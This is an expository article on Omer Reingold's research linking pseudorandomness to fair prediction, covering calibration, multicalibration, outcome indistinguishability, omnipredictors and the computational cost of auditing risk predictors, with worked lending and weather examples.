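# Omer Reingold on computational indistinguishability as a foundation for fair prediction

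## Background: limited observers, calibration and Reingold's route to fairness

Omer Reingold is a complexity theorist at Stanford University who studies what computers can do with limited time, memory or randomness. Reingold and several co-authors propose a test for programs that estimate the probability of an outcome for a person, such as a borrower repaying a loan. The test uses the program's probabilities to simulate outcomes, then asks whether an observer with limited computing power could tell them from the real ones. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), Dwork, Kim, Reingold and colleagues took this idea from the theory of pseudorandomness, the study of strings of bits that look random but aren't.

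### Randomness relative to an observer

*Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich 2008), an introduction to the field, describes four versions of a game in which Alice tosses a fair coin and Bob guesses how it will land. The coin behaves the same way in all four, and only Bob's information and equipment differ. In the first, Bob guesses before the toss and wins half the time. In the second, he guesses while the coin is in the air. Its motion already determines the result in principle, but he has no accurate information about the motion, so he still wins only half the time. In the third, his instruments record everything he needs, but he has no time to work through the readings, so he again wins half the time. In the fourth, the instruments feed a computer powerful enough to solve the equations of motion before the coin lands, and he can do much better.

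Goldreich concludes that randomness is relative to an observer's information and computing resources, and the theory focuses on the computing resources. Older theories treat randomness as a property of the object itself. Claude Shannon's information theory treats it as missing information, and Andrey Kolmogorov's theory treats it as missing structure, so that a string is random if no short program prints it. In both theories, a deterministic program cannot stretch a short random string into a longer one that is just as random. This becomes possible when randomness is judged relative to an observer with realistic computing resources.

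To make that precise, complexity theorists use a *distinguisher*: an algorithm D that receives a sample from one of two sources, X or Y, and outputs 0 or 1. Its *advantage* is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on each:

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|

A distinguisher that outputs 1 on 60% of the samples from X and 52% of those from Y has an advantage of 0.08. One that always outputs 1 has an advantage of zero, because its output is the same for both sources. The two sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if no distinguisher in a given class has more than a small advantage. The standard class contains every algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the sample, and "small" means smaller than one over any polynomial in that length, for long enough samples. The threshold is this strict because an observer with a larger advantage could repeat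 the experiment a feasible number of times and combine the results to tell the sources apart reliably.

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient deterministic algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that observers with limited computing power cannot tell from a truly random one. Printing the seed twice fails, because an observer can check whether the two halves of the string match, which they always do in this case and almost never do in a truly random string. A good generator's output also has a pattern, but no efficient algorithm can find it. With a 100-bit seed and a 200-bit output, the generator can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible strings, so an observer with unlimited time could detect the pattern by trying every seed. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Cryptography relies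 on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

The output of such a generator can replace real coin tosses in any efficient algorithm A that uses random bits. Suppose someone could efficiently find an input on which A answers "yes" 90% of the time with real coins and 80% of the time with the generator's bits. They could then build a distinguisher that runs A on that input, uses an unknown string as the coin tosses, and outputs 1 if A answers "yes". This distinguisher is efficient and has an advantage of 0.1, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient observer can tell the generator's output from random bits. So no one can efficiently find such an input. If the generator squares the length of its seed, an algorithm that needed a million coin tosses now needs only a thousand.

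The argument works because the definition covers *every* efficient test. Goldreich warns that the "random number generators" in ordinary software typically pass only some ad hoc statistical tests, which doesn't guarantee that they will pass another test or be suitable for another application.

### From small-memory algorithms to fairness

A general-purpose generator has to fool observers that may run longer than it does. But in *derandomization*, the field in which Reingold first became known, researchers want to remove randomness from an algorithm altogether, and they can let the generator use more resources than the algorithm it has to fool.

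Reingold's best-known result is a deterministic algorithm that decides whether a network of two-way links contains a route from point s to point t. It needs only logarithmic memory, roughly enough to hold a fixed number of positions in the network. A random walk can also do this with that little memory, since the walker stores only the current position and a count of steps. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the general statement, L = BPL, that randomness adds no power to computation with so little memory. According to WordDisk's *Omer Reingold*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, Reingold's algorithm earned the 2005 Grace Murray Hopper Award. He also shared the 2009 Gödel Prize with Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson for the zig-zag product, a way of building sparse but well-connected networks.

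Reingold turned to fairness with *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which he wrote with four co-authors and which appeared at a conference in 2012. He later became director of the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, a privately funded research programme. Its founding announcement, the Simons Foundation's *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes cryptography as a field in which theory played a "revolutionary role" and sets the aim of doing the same for fairness. The comparison is ambitious, because cryptographers could agree fairly early on what an eavesdropper must not learn, whereas people have argued about what fairness requires throughout the history of moral philosophy.

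### Calibration, and what averages hide

A *predictor* is a function that gives each individual a number between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability of some outcome, such as surviving five years after a cancer diagnosis, graduating on time, or repaying a loan. Lenders, hospitals and courts use these numbers. The first requirement is *calibration*, which means that among the people who receive the prediction v, about a fraction v have the outcome. If a bank's predictor gives 0.7 to a thousand borrowers, about 700 of them should repay.

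Calibration is worth having, but a predictor can be calibrated and still provide very little information. Suppose a town has two districts with equal numbers of borrowers, and 90% of borrowers repay in the first and 50% in the second. A predictor that gives every borrower in town a 0.7 chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated. But it underestimates the first district's repayment rate, and a bank that lends only at 0.8 or above would turn away every borrower there.

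The obvious remedy is to look at groups separately, and much of the early work on fairness in algorithms did so for a few groups. One popular criterion is *statistical parity*, which concerns decisions rather than predictions. It requires that a protected group S receive each decision at the same rate as everyone else. One advantage is that, if parity holds exactly, the decision a person receives reveals nothing about whether that person belongs to S. But Dwork and colleagues argue that parity can hold while individuals receive blatantly unfair treatment.

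Sometimes ignorance alone causes the unfairness. In one of their examples, the most talented students in S go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. An organisation that wants talent and knows only the majority's habits may select for economics. It can take the same share of S as of everyone else and still pick the wrong people from S. In other cases the unfairness is deliberate, as when a firm chooses unqualified members of S to build a bad record that justifies turning the group away later.

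Parity for a group S does not imply parity for its subsets, and an advertiser can exploit this. Suppose a burger restaurant would rather not serve members of S. The town has 1,000 people in S and 9,000 others, and the restaurant shows its advertisement to 10% of each, so to 100 people in S and 900 outside it. Parity holds exactly, but all 100 of the people it picked from S are vegetarians. Anyone who checks the meat-eaters in S separately will catch this, but the restaurant can then choose people in S who live too far away or never eat out, and it can respond to each further check with another evasion. An auditor who looks at a few broad groups is in much the same position as someone who trusts a random number generator because it passed a few statistical tests.

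Reingold's later work on *multicalibration* tries to close this gap by requiring calibration on a very large collection of overlapping groups at once. In 2012, he and his coauthors took a different approach, which initially did not use groups.

### Treating similar people similarly

Their principle is that people who are similar for the purpose of a given task should receive similar treatment. To state it mathematically, they assume a *similarity metric*, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance between any two individuals x and y for that task. A classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over decisions, and it has to satisfy

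D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people, where D measures how far apart two distributions are. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and the first has a 60% chance of approval, the second must have between 50% and 70%. The randomness in the decision is essential here. With a hard cut-off, two applicants on either side of the line would get 0% and 100%, however alike they were.

A classifier that treats everyone identically meets the condition trivially, so the authors use linear programming to find the classifier that meets it with the least loss to the lender or advertiser. The burger restaurant can no longer advertise to meat-eaters outside S while skipping those in S, provided that the metric puts the two groups close together.

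The guarantee is stronger than parity because it protects every pair of people, but it does not ensure parity. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which S makes up a tenth and the metric, which tracks credit scores, splits everyone into two clusters far apart. Nine-tenths of S fall into the low-credit cluster, along with an equal number of other people. A lender hostile to S can send that whole cluster an insulting advertisement designed to drive customers away. Everyone in the cluster gets the same treatment, so the similarity condition holds, but the lender loses 90% of S and only 10% of the rest. For such cases, they add a variant that enforces parity and relaxes the similarity condition between S and the rest.

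The harder problem is choosing the metric, which *Fairness Through Awareness* describes as one of the most challenging aspects of its framework. It suggests that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, with the public free to dispute it. Cynthia Dwork, the computer scientist who led the paper, said in Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016): "I don't think humans can agree on who should be treated similarly to whom." Dwork added that the same two people may need different metrics for different purposes, since discriminating makes sense in advertising hair products but is illegal in advertising financial products.

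The number of pairs makes the problem worse, since a million people form about 500 billion. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), which Reingold also co-wrote, therefore requires only that a panel of experts score a small sample of pairs. No method can guarantee the original condition for all pairs from a sample alone, so the paper aims for a weaker guarantee that can still be proved.

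### What a 30% chance means for one person

Some decisions seem to have a natural metric. For example, two loan applicants are similar if they are about equally likely to repay. This metric assumes that each applicant has a probability of repaying and that somebody could find it out. In a lecture covered by Northeastern University's *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*, Dwork raised the difficulty that no one knows the probability of an event that cannot be repeated.

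A doctor tells a patient that there is a 30% chance that a tumour will spread. The tumour will either spread or not, and the case can't be repeated, so the number is usually taken to refer to patients of the same type. Among people of this age with a tumour of this shape, it spreads in 30 out of 100. This interpretation works when the types are broad, but it fails when the predictor uses a whole genome or years of browsing history, because then each person is the only member of their type. Even thirty yes-or-no facts about a person allow more than a billion combinations.

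Another answer is that Nature, meaning whatever process produces the outcomes, assigns each patient a probability and then tosses a biased coin. Data cannot confirm this. Suppose that in one world Nature tosses a 30% coin for every patient, and in another it settled long ago which 30% of patients will see their tumours spread. Each patient gets only one outcome, so if the choice in the second world follows no detectable pattern, the hospital records look alike in both. A doctor then cannot learn whether a patient's "true" probability is 0.3 or is instead 0 or 1. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on this problem for decades. *Outcome Indistinguishability*, by Dwork and colleagues, cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who reviewed nine conceptions of probability, proposed a new approach, and concluded that individual risk remains elusive.

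They leave open whether Nature tosses coins. In their opening example, Nature fixes the outcome in advance, "yes" for half of the population and "no" for the other half. If the two halves are easy to tell apart, a predictor can come close to the truth. If no efficient observer can guess a person's half with much better than even odds, then predicting 1/2 for everybody is the best that limited computation allows, and no such observer would notice if Nature started tossing fair coins instead. Bob is in the same position in the third game, where the answer is fixed but he cannot work it out. The patient's 30% can then be judged only together with the predictor's other numbers, and refuting it means finding a pattern in the records that the predictions, taken together, fail to match.

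## Fair prediction as passing every test in a chosen class

Once the outcomes are known, anyone can find people whom the predictions fail to match. If a bank gave a thousand borrowers a 0.7 chance of repaying, it can later pick out the 300 or so who defaulted, for whom 0.7 was far too high. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which Reingold co-wrote, gives a similar example about the weather. A program forecasts ten winter days a year ahead, giving each a 0.8 chance of rain in city A and a 0.2 chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A objects that her city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than equally sunny days in B. She is right, but nobody could tell A's sunny days from its rainy ones a year ahead, so the forecasts were as good as they could be.

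Other complaints are better founded. Suppose a lender puts its effort into predicting repayment outside a poor community S, where there is more money to make, and gives everyone in S the average repayment rate there. As in the town with two districts, the predictor is calibrated, but good borrowers are denied loans because of it. Unlike in the mayor's case, the lender could have identified this group beforehand from its own records, with a reasonable amount of computation.

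### Groups that a bounded computation can identify

Multicalibration protects every group in a chosen collection C. Each group comes with a small program that takes a person's record and outputs whether the person belongs. C might contain every group that four yes-or-no attributes pick out, such as self-employed renters under 30 with no earlier loan. If there are 100 attributes on file, four of them can pick out about 63 million such groups. These groups overlap heavily, and many have nothing to do with race, sex or any other legally protected trait. At the extreme, C could contain every group that an efficient program can recognise. It shouldn't contain every possible group, because each person would then count as a group of one and the predictor would have to be right about everybody, which is impossible to learn from a modest sample of outcomes.

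Write q(i) for the probability that Nature gives person i, and p(i) for the prediction. *Multiaccuracy* requires the average prediction to be about right on every group:

|E[q(i) | i ∈ S] − E[p(i) | i ∈ S]| ≤ α for every S in C

Here E is the average over people drawn at random from the population, and α is a small tolerance. Nobody observes q(i), but its average over a group is the share of the group that has the outcome, and anyone can estimate that from records. *Multicalibration* applies the same condition separately to the people in each group who received the same prediction v:

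|E[q(i) | i ∈ S and p(i) = v] − v| ≤ α for every S in C and every v

It exempts values of v that are very rare in S, since there are too few samples to check them, but these values together cover at most a fraction α of S.

Kanade (2026), in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction*, gives a small example of how much the extra condition adds. Each person has three yes-or-no attributes, all eight combinations are equally common, and the outcome happens exactly when at least two attributes are "yes". The predictor applies this rule but reverses the third attribute, and C contains only groups that depend on the first two. The predictor is right whenever the first two attributes agree, because they settle the outcome. When they disagree, it is wrong about everybody, but half of these people have the outcome and half get a prediction of 1, so the average prediction still matches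 the average outcome. The predictor is therefore perfectly multiaccurate but wrong about half the population. A cruder rule, which predicts the outcome only when the first two attributes are both "yes", is wrong about a quarter. The multiaccurate predictor fails calibration, since only half of the people with a prediction of 1 have the outcome.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues deliberately made α limit the error in each slice, meaning the people in S with prediction v, relative to the size of that slice. If α limited each slice's share of the error in the whole population, a predictor could scatter people at random over so many values that every slice would be too small to exceed the limit. Kanade's version prevents this by adding up the errors over all the slices of a group before comparing the total with the tolerance.

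### Comparing real and simulated outcomes

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and colleagues arrive at nearly the same conditions from the theory of pseudorandomness. Draw a person i at random from the population. A distinguisher A receives the person's record together with either the real outcome y or a simulated outcome y′, which is 1 with probability p(i). The predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* for a class of distinguishers if every A in the class has

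|Pr[A(i, y) = 1] − Pr[A(i, y′) = 1]| ≤ ε

The people come from the same population in both cases, so only the outcomes can give the simulation away. The authors call this version *no-access*, because the distinguisher does not receive the predictions. In the *sample-access* version it also receives the prediction for the person in question:

|Pr[A(i, y, p(i)) = 1] − Pr[A(i, y′, p(i)) = 1]| ≤ ε

They also define stricter versions, in which distinguishers can query the predictor about other people or read its code. In every version, an output of 1 is neither good nor bad. A distinguisher may output 1 for people who repay or for people who default, and the predictor passes if the distinguisher outputs 1 about equally often on real and simulated data.

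Comparing the predictions directly with Nature's probabilities, by giving the distinguisher a real outcome along with either q(i) or p(i), would require knowing q(i), which nobody does. Dwork and colleagues also show that this condition would be too strong. Suppose a distinguisher outputs 0 with probability equal to the gap between the outcome and the number it receives. If Nature fixes every outcome in advance, q(i) always equals the outcome, so the distinguisher never outputs 0 when given q(i). A predictor can match that only by getting almost every outcome right.

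### Why the two ideas coincide

Every group corresponds to a distinguisher. Given a group S, let A output 1 when the person is in S and the outcome is 1. On real data this happens with probability Pr[i ∈ S] × E[q(i) | i ∈ S], and on simulated data p(i) takes the place of q(i). The advantage of A is therefore

Pr[i ∈ S] × |E[q(i) | i ∈ S] − E[p(i) | i ∈ S]|

which is the size of the group times the predictor's error on it. If no distinguisher of this kind has an advantage above αγ, the average prediction is within α of the truth on every group that makes up at least a fraction γ of the population. To keep errors below 0.1 in groups as small as 1% of the population, ε has to be 0.001.

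Conversely, every deterministic distinguisher A corresponds to two groups. Let T contain the people for whom A outputs 1 when the outcome is 1, and let U contain the people for whom A outputs 1 when the outcome is 0. Then A outputs 1 exactly when the person is in T and has outcome 1, or is in U and has outcome 0. Its advantage is at most the predictor's error on T times the size of T, plus the same product for U. Multiaccuracy with tolerance ε/2 on both groups therefore keeps the advantage within ε. Testing membership in either group takes one run of A, so simple distinguishers correspond to simple groups.

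Apart from these changes in tolerance, no-access indistinguishability and multiaccuracy are the same requirement. Sample-access indistinguishability matches multicalibration by nearly the same argument. A distinguisher that receives p(i) can check the slice of a group S with prediction v by outputting 1 when the person is in that slice and the outcome is 1. Dwork and colleagues round the predictions to m possible values so that the number of slices is finite. This requires a smaller ε, because the smallest slice that has to be right is a fraction α/m of a group that may itself be only a fraction γ of the population, and an error of α there produces an advantage of only α²γ/m.

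### A lending example

Suppose half of a population of borrowers each repay with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. A predictor that gives everyone 0.6 is calibrated, because 0.6 is the average repayment probability. Simulated outcomes are drawn using that prediction. A distinguisher that outputs 1 when a borrower is in the 0.9 half and repaid does so in 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of real cases and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.15.

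The test that detects the error also shows how to correct it. Raising the prediction for the strong half from 0.6 to 0.9 removes the error for half of the borrowers, so the mean squared error against the true probabilities falls from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.045. The prediction for the weak half is still 0.6, and the test "weak half and repaid" outputs 1 in 15% of real cases and 30% of simulated ones. Lowering that prediction to 0.3 reduces the mean squared error to 0.

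Real tests would rarely separate the halves so cleanly. Suppose the only useful test in the class splits the borrowers into two equal groups, one 70% strong and the other 30% strong. Their repayment rates are 0.72 and 0.48, so the test "mostly strong group and repaid" has an advantage of 0.06. Correcting the predictions for both groups lowers the squared error from 0.09 to 0.0756, and the class has no other test that would lower it further.

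If no test in the class can tell the halves apart better than chance, the original prediction of 0.6 stands, even though no borrower has a 0.6 chance of repaying. Rothblum writes in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that predictors can withstand very powerful scrutiny, but that it is also possible to "learn an incorrect model" that no efficient inspection will refute. A strong borrower who is denied a loan because of the 0.6 may find little comfort in the guarantee, which is only that nobody limited to those tests could have shown the bank its mistake.

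### The audit-and-update algorithm

The same kind of correction works for any class of distinguishers. The algorithm of Dwork and colleagues starts by predicting 1/2 for everybody. In each round it computes, for every distinguisher A in the class, the signed advantage

Δ = Pr[A outputs 1 on real data] − Pr[A outputs 1 on simulated data]

If every Δ is between −ε and ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it takes a distinguisher with a larger advantage and replaces each p(i) with

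p(i) + (Δ/2) × d(i), where d(i) = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)

and it cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The factor d(i) is 1 for people on whom A outputs 1 only if the outcome is 1, and −1 for people on whom A outputs 1 only if the outcome is 0. It is 0 for everyone else, so their predictions don't change. In the lending example, the first update would raise the strong half from 0.6 to 0.675. The full jump to 0.9 follows the earlier algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which shifts a whole group or slice by its average error.

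The algorithm has to stop, because every update brings the predictions closer to the truth by at least a fixed amount. The proof tracks the mean squared error E[(q(i) − p(i))²]. Nobody can compute this number without knowing q(i), but the algorithm never uses it. A short calculation gives

Δ = E[(q(i) − p(i)) × d(i)]

so a large advantage means that d points from the current predictions towards the true probabilities. Expanding the square shows that the update lowers the error by Δ² − (Δ²/4) × E[d(i)²]. Since d(i)² is never more than 1, the drop is at least ¾Δ², which is more than ¾ε². Cutting off at 0 and 1 can only help, because the true probabilities lie in that range. With every prediction at 1/2, the squared error starts at no more than 1/4, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(3ε²) updates. For ε = 0.05 that is 133, however many distinguishers there are and however Nature produces the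 outcomes.

This count also limits the size of the finished predictor, which complexity theorists measure by the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes it. Each update adds two copies of a distinguisher, one for each possible outcome, and a little arithmetic. If the distinguishers have size at most s, the predictor has size O(s/ε²), meaning at most a constant times s/ε². The bound also holds for the sample-access version, because the circuit has already computed the current prediction and can feed it into the distinguisher. The bound does not depend on how complex the real process is. Even if repayment depends on a thousand interacting causes, a predictor not much larger than the tests will pass all of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who build multicalibrated predictors directly, get a bound of O(s/(α⁴γ)) for groups that make up at least a fraction γ of the population.

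Each correction lowers the squared error, so this kind of fairness does not conflict with accuracy, whereas requiring equal error rates across groups sometimes does. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a bank can turn any predictor, such as a neural network, into a multicalibrated one whose mean squared error exceeds the original's by less than 6α. If the process changes the predictions substantially, the new ones are more accurate.

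### The cost of finding a violated group

A small predictor always exists, but finding it requires data. The amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers, so squaring that number doubles the logarithm. Later checks depend on predictions shaped by earlier data, so a chance pattern in reused data can look real. Collecting fresh data for every round solves this, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need less data because they use techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any answer depends on a single person's data.

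Computing time is the bigger obstacle. Checking 63 million groups one by one is feasible, but if ten attributes define a group instead of four, there are more than 10 quadrillion. A faster search has to exploit some structure in the collection of groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that such a search is as hard as a known problem, *weak agnostic learning*.

In agnostic learning, an algorithm receives labelled examples and has to predict the labels nearly as well as the best rule in some class, with no assumption about where the labels come from. In the weak version, the algorithm only has to find a rule that beats guessing by a noticeable margin whenever some rule in the class does. Suppose each rule in the class assigns −1 or 1 to every person, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. A rule's correlation is the average of its value times the label. A (ρ, τ)-weak agnostic learner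 outputs a rule with a correlation of at least τ whenever the class contains one with a correlation of at least ρ. τ can be smaller than ρ, and the output need not belong to the class.

Such a learner can find an error when each person's label is the real outcome minus the prediction. In the lending example, these labels average 0.3 in the strong half and −0.3 in the weak half, so the rule "1 for strong, −1 for weak" has a correlation of 0.3 with them. The learner may return a different rule, but any rule that correlates with the labels can be used to correct the predictions. Kanade shows that adding τ times the rule's value to the predictions lowers the squared error by at least τ², so the process ends within 1/τ² rounds. For multicalibration, the learner searches separately among the people at each predicted value.

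The reduction also works the other way. Given a multicalibrated predictor of the labels in any labelling problem, we can answer "yes" wherever it exceeds 1/2 and "no" elsewhere. If some rule in the class correlates well with the labels, these answers will also correlate with the labels, so a fast method for multicalibration would also be a fast weak agnostic learner. Multiaccuracy is not enough for this, as the predictor with the backwards attribute shows.

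For many natural classes, computer scientists think that no such fast method exists. Even for linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the attributes with a threshold, finding the rule that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, and Kanade reports a conjecture that the task stays hard even if the answer need not be linear. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under cryptographic assumptions, the time needed for multicalibration must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. A group that a predictor treats badly can therefore be hard to find for the same kind of reason that the pattern in a pseudorandom generator's output is hard to find.

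### Tests, features and outcomes

Somebody has to choose the class of tests, and a predictor that passes all of them may still fail tests outside the class. The choice of ε matters as much. With ε = 0.01, a predictor can predict 0 for everyone in a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, even if all of them repay, because the advantage is only 0.005. Protecting small minorities requires a smaller ε, which takes more data and possibly a larger predictor.

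The distinguishers can also use only the recorded features. If a bank records nothing about its borrowers except whether they belong to S, no amount of computing power will separate the strong borrowers in S from the weak ones. Richer records help only if they contain the right information. Dwork and colleagues point out that a genome identifies almost everyone but does not determine whether a person can repay a loan. When useful features become available, the algorithm can resume from the current predictor with new tests that use them. Only a limited number of such additions can matter, since each one that exposes an advantage above ε leads to an update that reduces the remaining squared error.

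The mathematics does not determine which outcome to predict. A bank could record whether a loan was repaid on time, whether it was eventually repaid, or how much profit the bank made, and a predictor that passes every test for one of these outcomes may fail for another. Under both definitions, predictions are tested against the recorded outcome, even where past discrimination has shaped it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues offer multicalibration only as a protection against unfairness that arises while an algorithm learns from the data.

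## How far the comparison with pseudorandom generators holds

A pseudorandom generator is a simple deterministic program whose output looks random. Dwork and colleagues point out that their predictor does the reverse. Nature may follow deterministic laws too complex for anyone to compute, and the predictor replaces it with a simple random process that looks up a probability and tosses a coin.

A generator's bits can replace real coin tosses because any algorithm that behaved differently on them would be a distinguisher. The same argument applies to decisions. If a lending rule lost noticeably more on real borrowers than on simulated ones, its losses could be used to tell the two apart. A bank can therefore estimate a rule's losses by testing it on simulated outcomes, whose probabilities it knows exactly.

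### One predictor for many decisions

In 2022 Reingold and four co-authors used this kind of reasoning to introduce the *omnipredictor*, a predictor that a bank trains once. The bank can later adapt its predictions to any loss function in a large family and do nearly as well as the best rule in a comparison class for that loss function. A *loss function* ℓ(a, y) measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how bad action a is when the outcome is y.

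Suppose a commercial bank loses 1 when it lends to someone who defaults and 0.25 when it turns away someone who would have repaid. If a borrower repays with probability p, the average loss is 1 − p from lending and 0.25p from refusing, so the bank should lend when p is above 0.8. A public development fund might instead lose 0.25 on a default and 1 when it turns away someone who would have repaid. It should lend when p is above 0.2, so both lenders can use the same predictions with different cut-offs.

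This would be plainly right if the predictions were the true probabilities, but they may be far from them. Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, give a short proof that it works anyway. Let a(i) be the cheapest action for person i if the prediction p(i) is right, and let c be any rule in the comparison class. As before, y is the real outcome and y′ the simulated one. The proof starts by replacing real outcomes with simulated ones:

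E[ℓ(a(i), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(a(i), y′)] + ε

The action a(i) depends only on p(i), so a test that receives the prediction and the outcome can compute the loss and output 1 with that probability. Its advantage is the gap between the two average losses, which is therefore at most ε. Next, simulated outcomes really do occur with probability p(i), so no rule can beat a(i) on them:

E[ℓ(a(i), y′)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(i), y′)]

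Finally, a test that runs c and computes its loss allows the real outcomes to return, again at a cost of at most ε:

E[ℓ(c(i), y′)] ≤ E[ℓ(c(i), y)] + ε

Together these mean that the bank's real loss is at most 2ε higher than that of any rule in the class. With ε = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.02 per borrower on average.

The earlier lending example shows what goes wrong when a test is missing. Half of the borrowers repay with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3, but the predictor gives everyone 0.6. The commercial bank's cut-off is 0.8, so it lends to nobody and has an average loss of 0.15. Lending only to the strong half would reduce the loss to 0.0875. On simulated outcomes, however, strong borrowers default 40% of the time and the loss from that rule appears to be 0.275, so the bank has no reason to adopt it. A test that computed the rule's loss would distinguish real from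 simulated outcomes with an advantage of 0.1875. If the predictions were corrected to 0.9 and 0.3, the bank's cut-off would lead it to lend only to the strong half.

The proof uses calibration to replace the real outcomes and multiaccuracy to restore them, so it doesn't require full multicalibration. The original 2022 theorem assumed a form of multicalibration and covered only convex loss functions that don't change too abruptly. Reingold and other co-authors removed both restrictions in 2023. If the loss also depends on something else about the borrower, such as the size of the loan, Dwork, Lin and colleagues require the predictor to be multicalibrated with respect to that information. All of these results assume that the action doesn't affect the outcome, which is not always realistic, since a high interest rate can itself cause a default.

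### A predictor larger than its tests

A cryptographic generator fools distinguishers that run far longer than it does. The predictors described so far can't do this, because the audit-and-update algorithm builds them from copies of the distinguishers and so makes them larger than the distinguishers.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for predictors of this type. They noticed that no-access outcome indistinguishability is the same problem as *leakage simulation* in cryptography, where a few bits of information about a secret leak out. A simulator that knows the secret tries to produce fake bits that an attacker cannot tell from the leaked ones. If it can do so with little computation, the leak is no threat. The leaked bits correspond to the outcome and the simulator to the predictor. Cryptographers had already proved that a simulator must call the distinguishers at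 least on the order of 1/ε² times, so the same bound applies to predictors. The update algorithm matches this bound up to a constant factor.

Dwork, Lin and colleagues conclude that no small predictor can fool all polynomial-size distinguishers as a pseudorandom generator does. Their proof covers only predictors that use the distinguishers as black boxes, running them on the record of the person in question without exploiting how they work. All the algorithms in the literature at the time did this, but the theorem does not rule out a smaller predictor built another way.

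The generators used in derandomization are a closer match to the predictor, since they too may use more resources than the algorithms they fool. Allowing the predictor this extra size also lets the update algorithm produce it without any unproved assumption, whereas cryptographic generators exist only if one-way functions do.

### Tests that query the predictor or read its code

The size problem becomes much worse when tests can interact with the predictor. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. In the tests described so far, the board sees only patients' files, each with an outcome and perhaps a prediction. In the *oracle-access* version of outcome indistinguishability, the board can also get the program's prediction for any patient, including patients who are not in the files. In the *code-access* version, it can read the program's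 code.

The update algorithm still works, but when it adds a test that makes q queries, the new predictor answers them by containing q copies of the old predictor. The predictor's size grows by a factor of at least q in every round, and for tests of size s the bound on its size becomes s·q^O(1/ε²). With ε = 0.1, the algorithm makes at most 33 updates. If the tests make no queries, the finished predictor contains at most 66 copies of them. If each test makes ten queries, the bound rises to more than 10^33 copies.

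The bound on the predictor's size is larger still when the tests can read its code, because longer code gives them more to read and Dwork and colleagues let the tests grow with it. If a test's size can be the square of the predictor's length, each update roughly squares that length. Starting from records of d bits, 33 squarings give d raised to a power of more than 8 billion. The general bound is d^(2^O(1/ε²)). Like the smaller bounds, it does not depend on how complex Nature is.

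### Checking answers that a test cannot compute

These are upper bounds, but Dwork and colleagues show that for query access much of the growth is unavoidable if counting cliques is hard. A *clique* is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The obvious way to count cliques of k points in a network of n points is to check every set of k points, which takes about n^k time. They assume that every algorithm, including randomised ones, needs at least n^(αk) time for some fixed α above 0.

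They then design a population in which each "person" is a network. In one group the outcome depends on the number of triangles, in the next on the number of four-point cliques, and so on up to cliques of k points. They derive the outcome, a single bit, from the count so that predicting it is as hard as counting. One test counts the triangles and checks the outcomes in the triangle group. To pass, a predictor has to be right about nearly every network in that group.

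Counting four-point cliques directly would take too long, so the test for them uses the predictor's answers about triangles. For each point v, it gets from the predictor the number of triangles in the network formed by v's neighbours, since each of these triangles makes a four-point clique with v. It adds up these numbers and divides by four, because each clique is counted once from each of its points. This takes n rounds of queries and little other computation. The test for five-point cliques uses the predictor's answers about four-point cliques, and so on. No test takes much more than n³ steps, yet a predictor that passes all of them must be able to count cliques of k points.

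The predictor may still be wrong about a few networks, and a chain of tests that relied on single answers would multiply these errors. Each test therefore uses a method by Goldreich and Rothblum, which recovers the count for any network from the predictor's answers about several random ones.

The result holds for ε = 1/(100k), so the exponent in the predictor's running time must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. In the known construction it grows in proportion to 1/ε², and the best possible rate could lie anywhere between the two. Under query access, then, some Natures have no simple model that passes even simple tests, whereas under sample access a predictor of size O(s/ε²) always exists.

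Dwork and colleagues argue that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in criminal courts, "should at the very least have query access" to the predictor. In the clique population, a small predictor can pass every test of a given size that uses only past records and predictions, but it will fail some test of the same size that can query it. An auditor with fixed computing power can therefore detect more with query access.

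The theorem proves that query access can matter, but for a population that would not come up in court. It also doesn't cover the most familiar reason for wanting query access, which is to change the sex on an applicant's record and see whether the prediction changes. That test reveals something only about the predictor. Its result is the same whether the recorded outcomes are real or simulated, so its distinguishing advantage is zero. The theorem therefore supports query access for auditors who use the predictor's answers to check outcomes, but audits that test only the predictor need a different justification.

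### The hardness assumptions after October 2026

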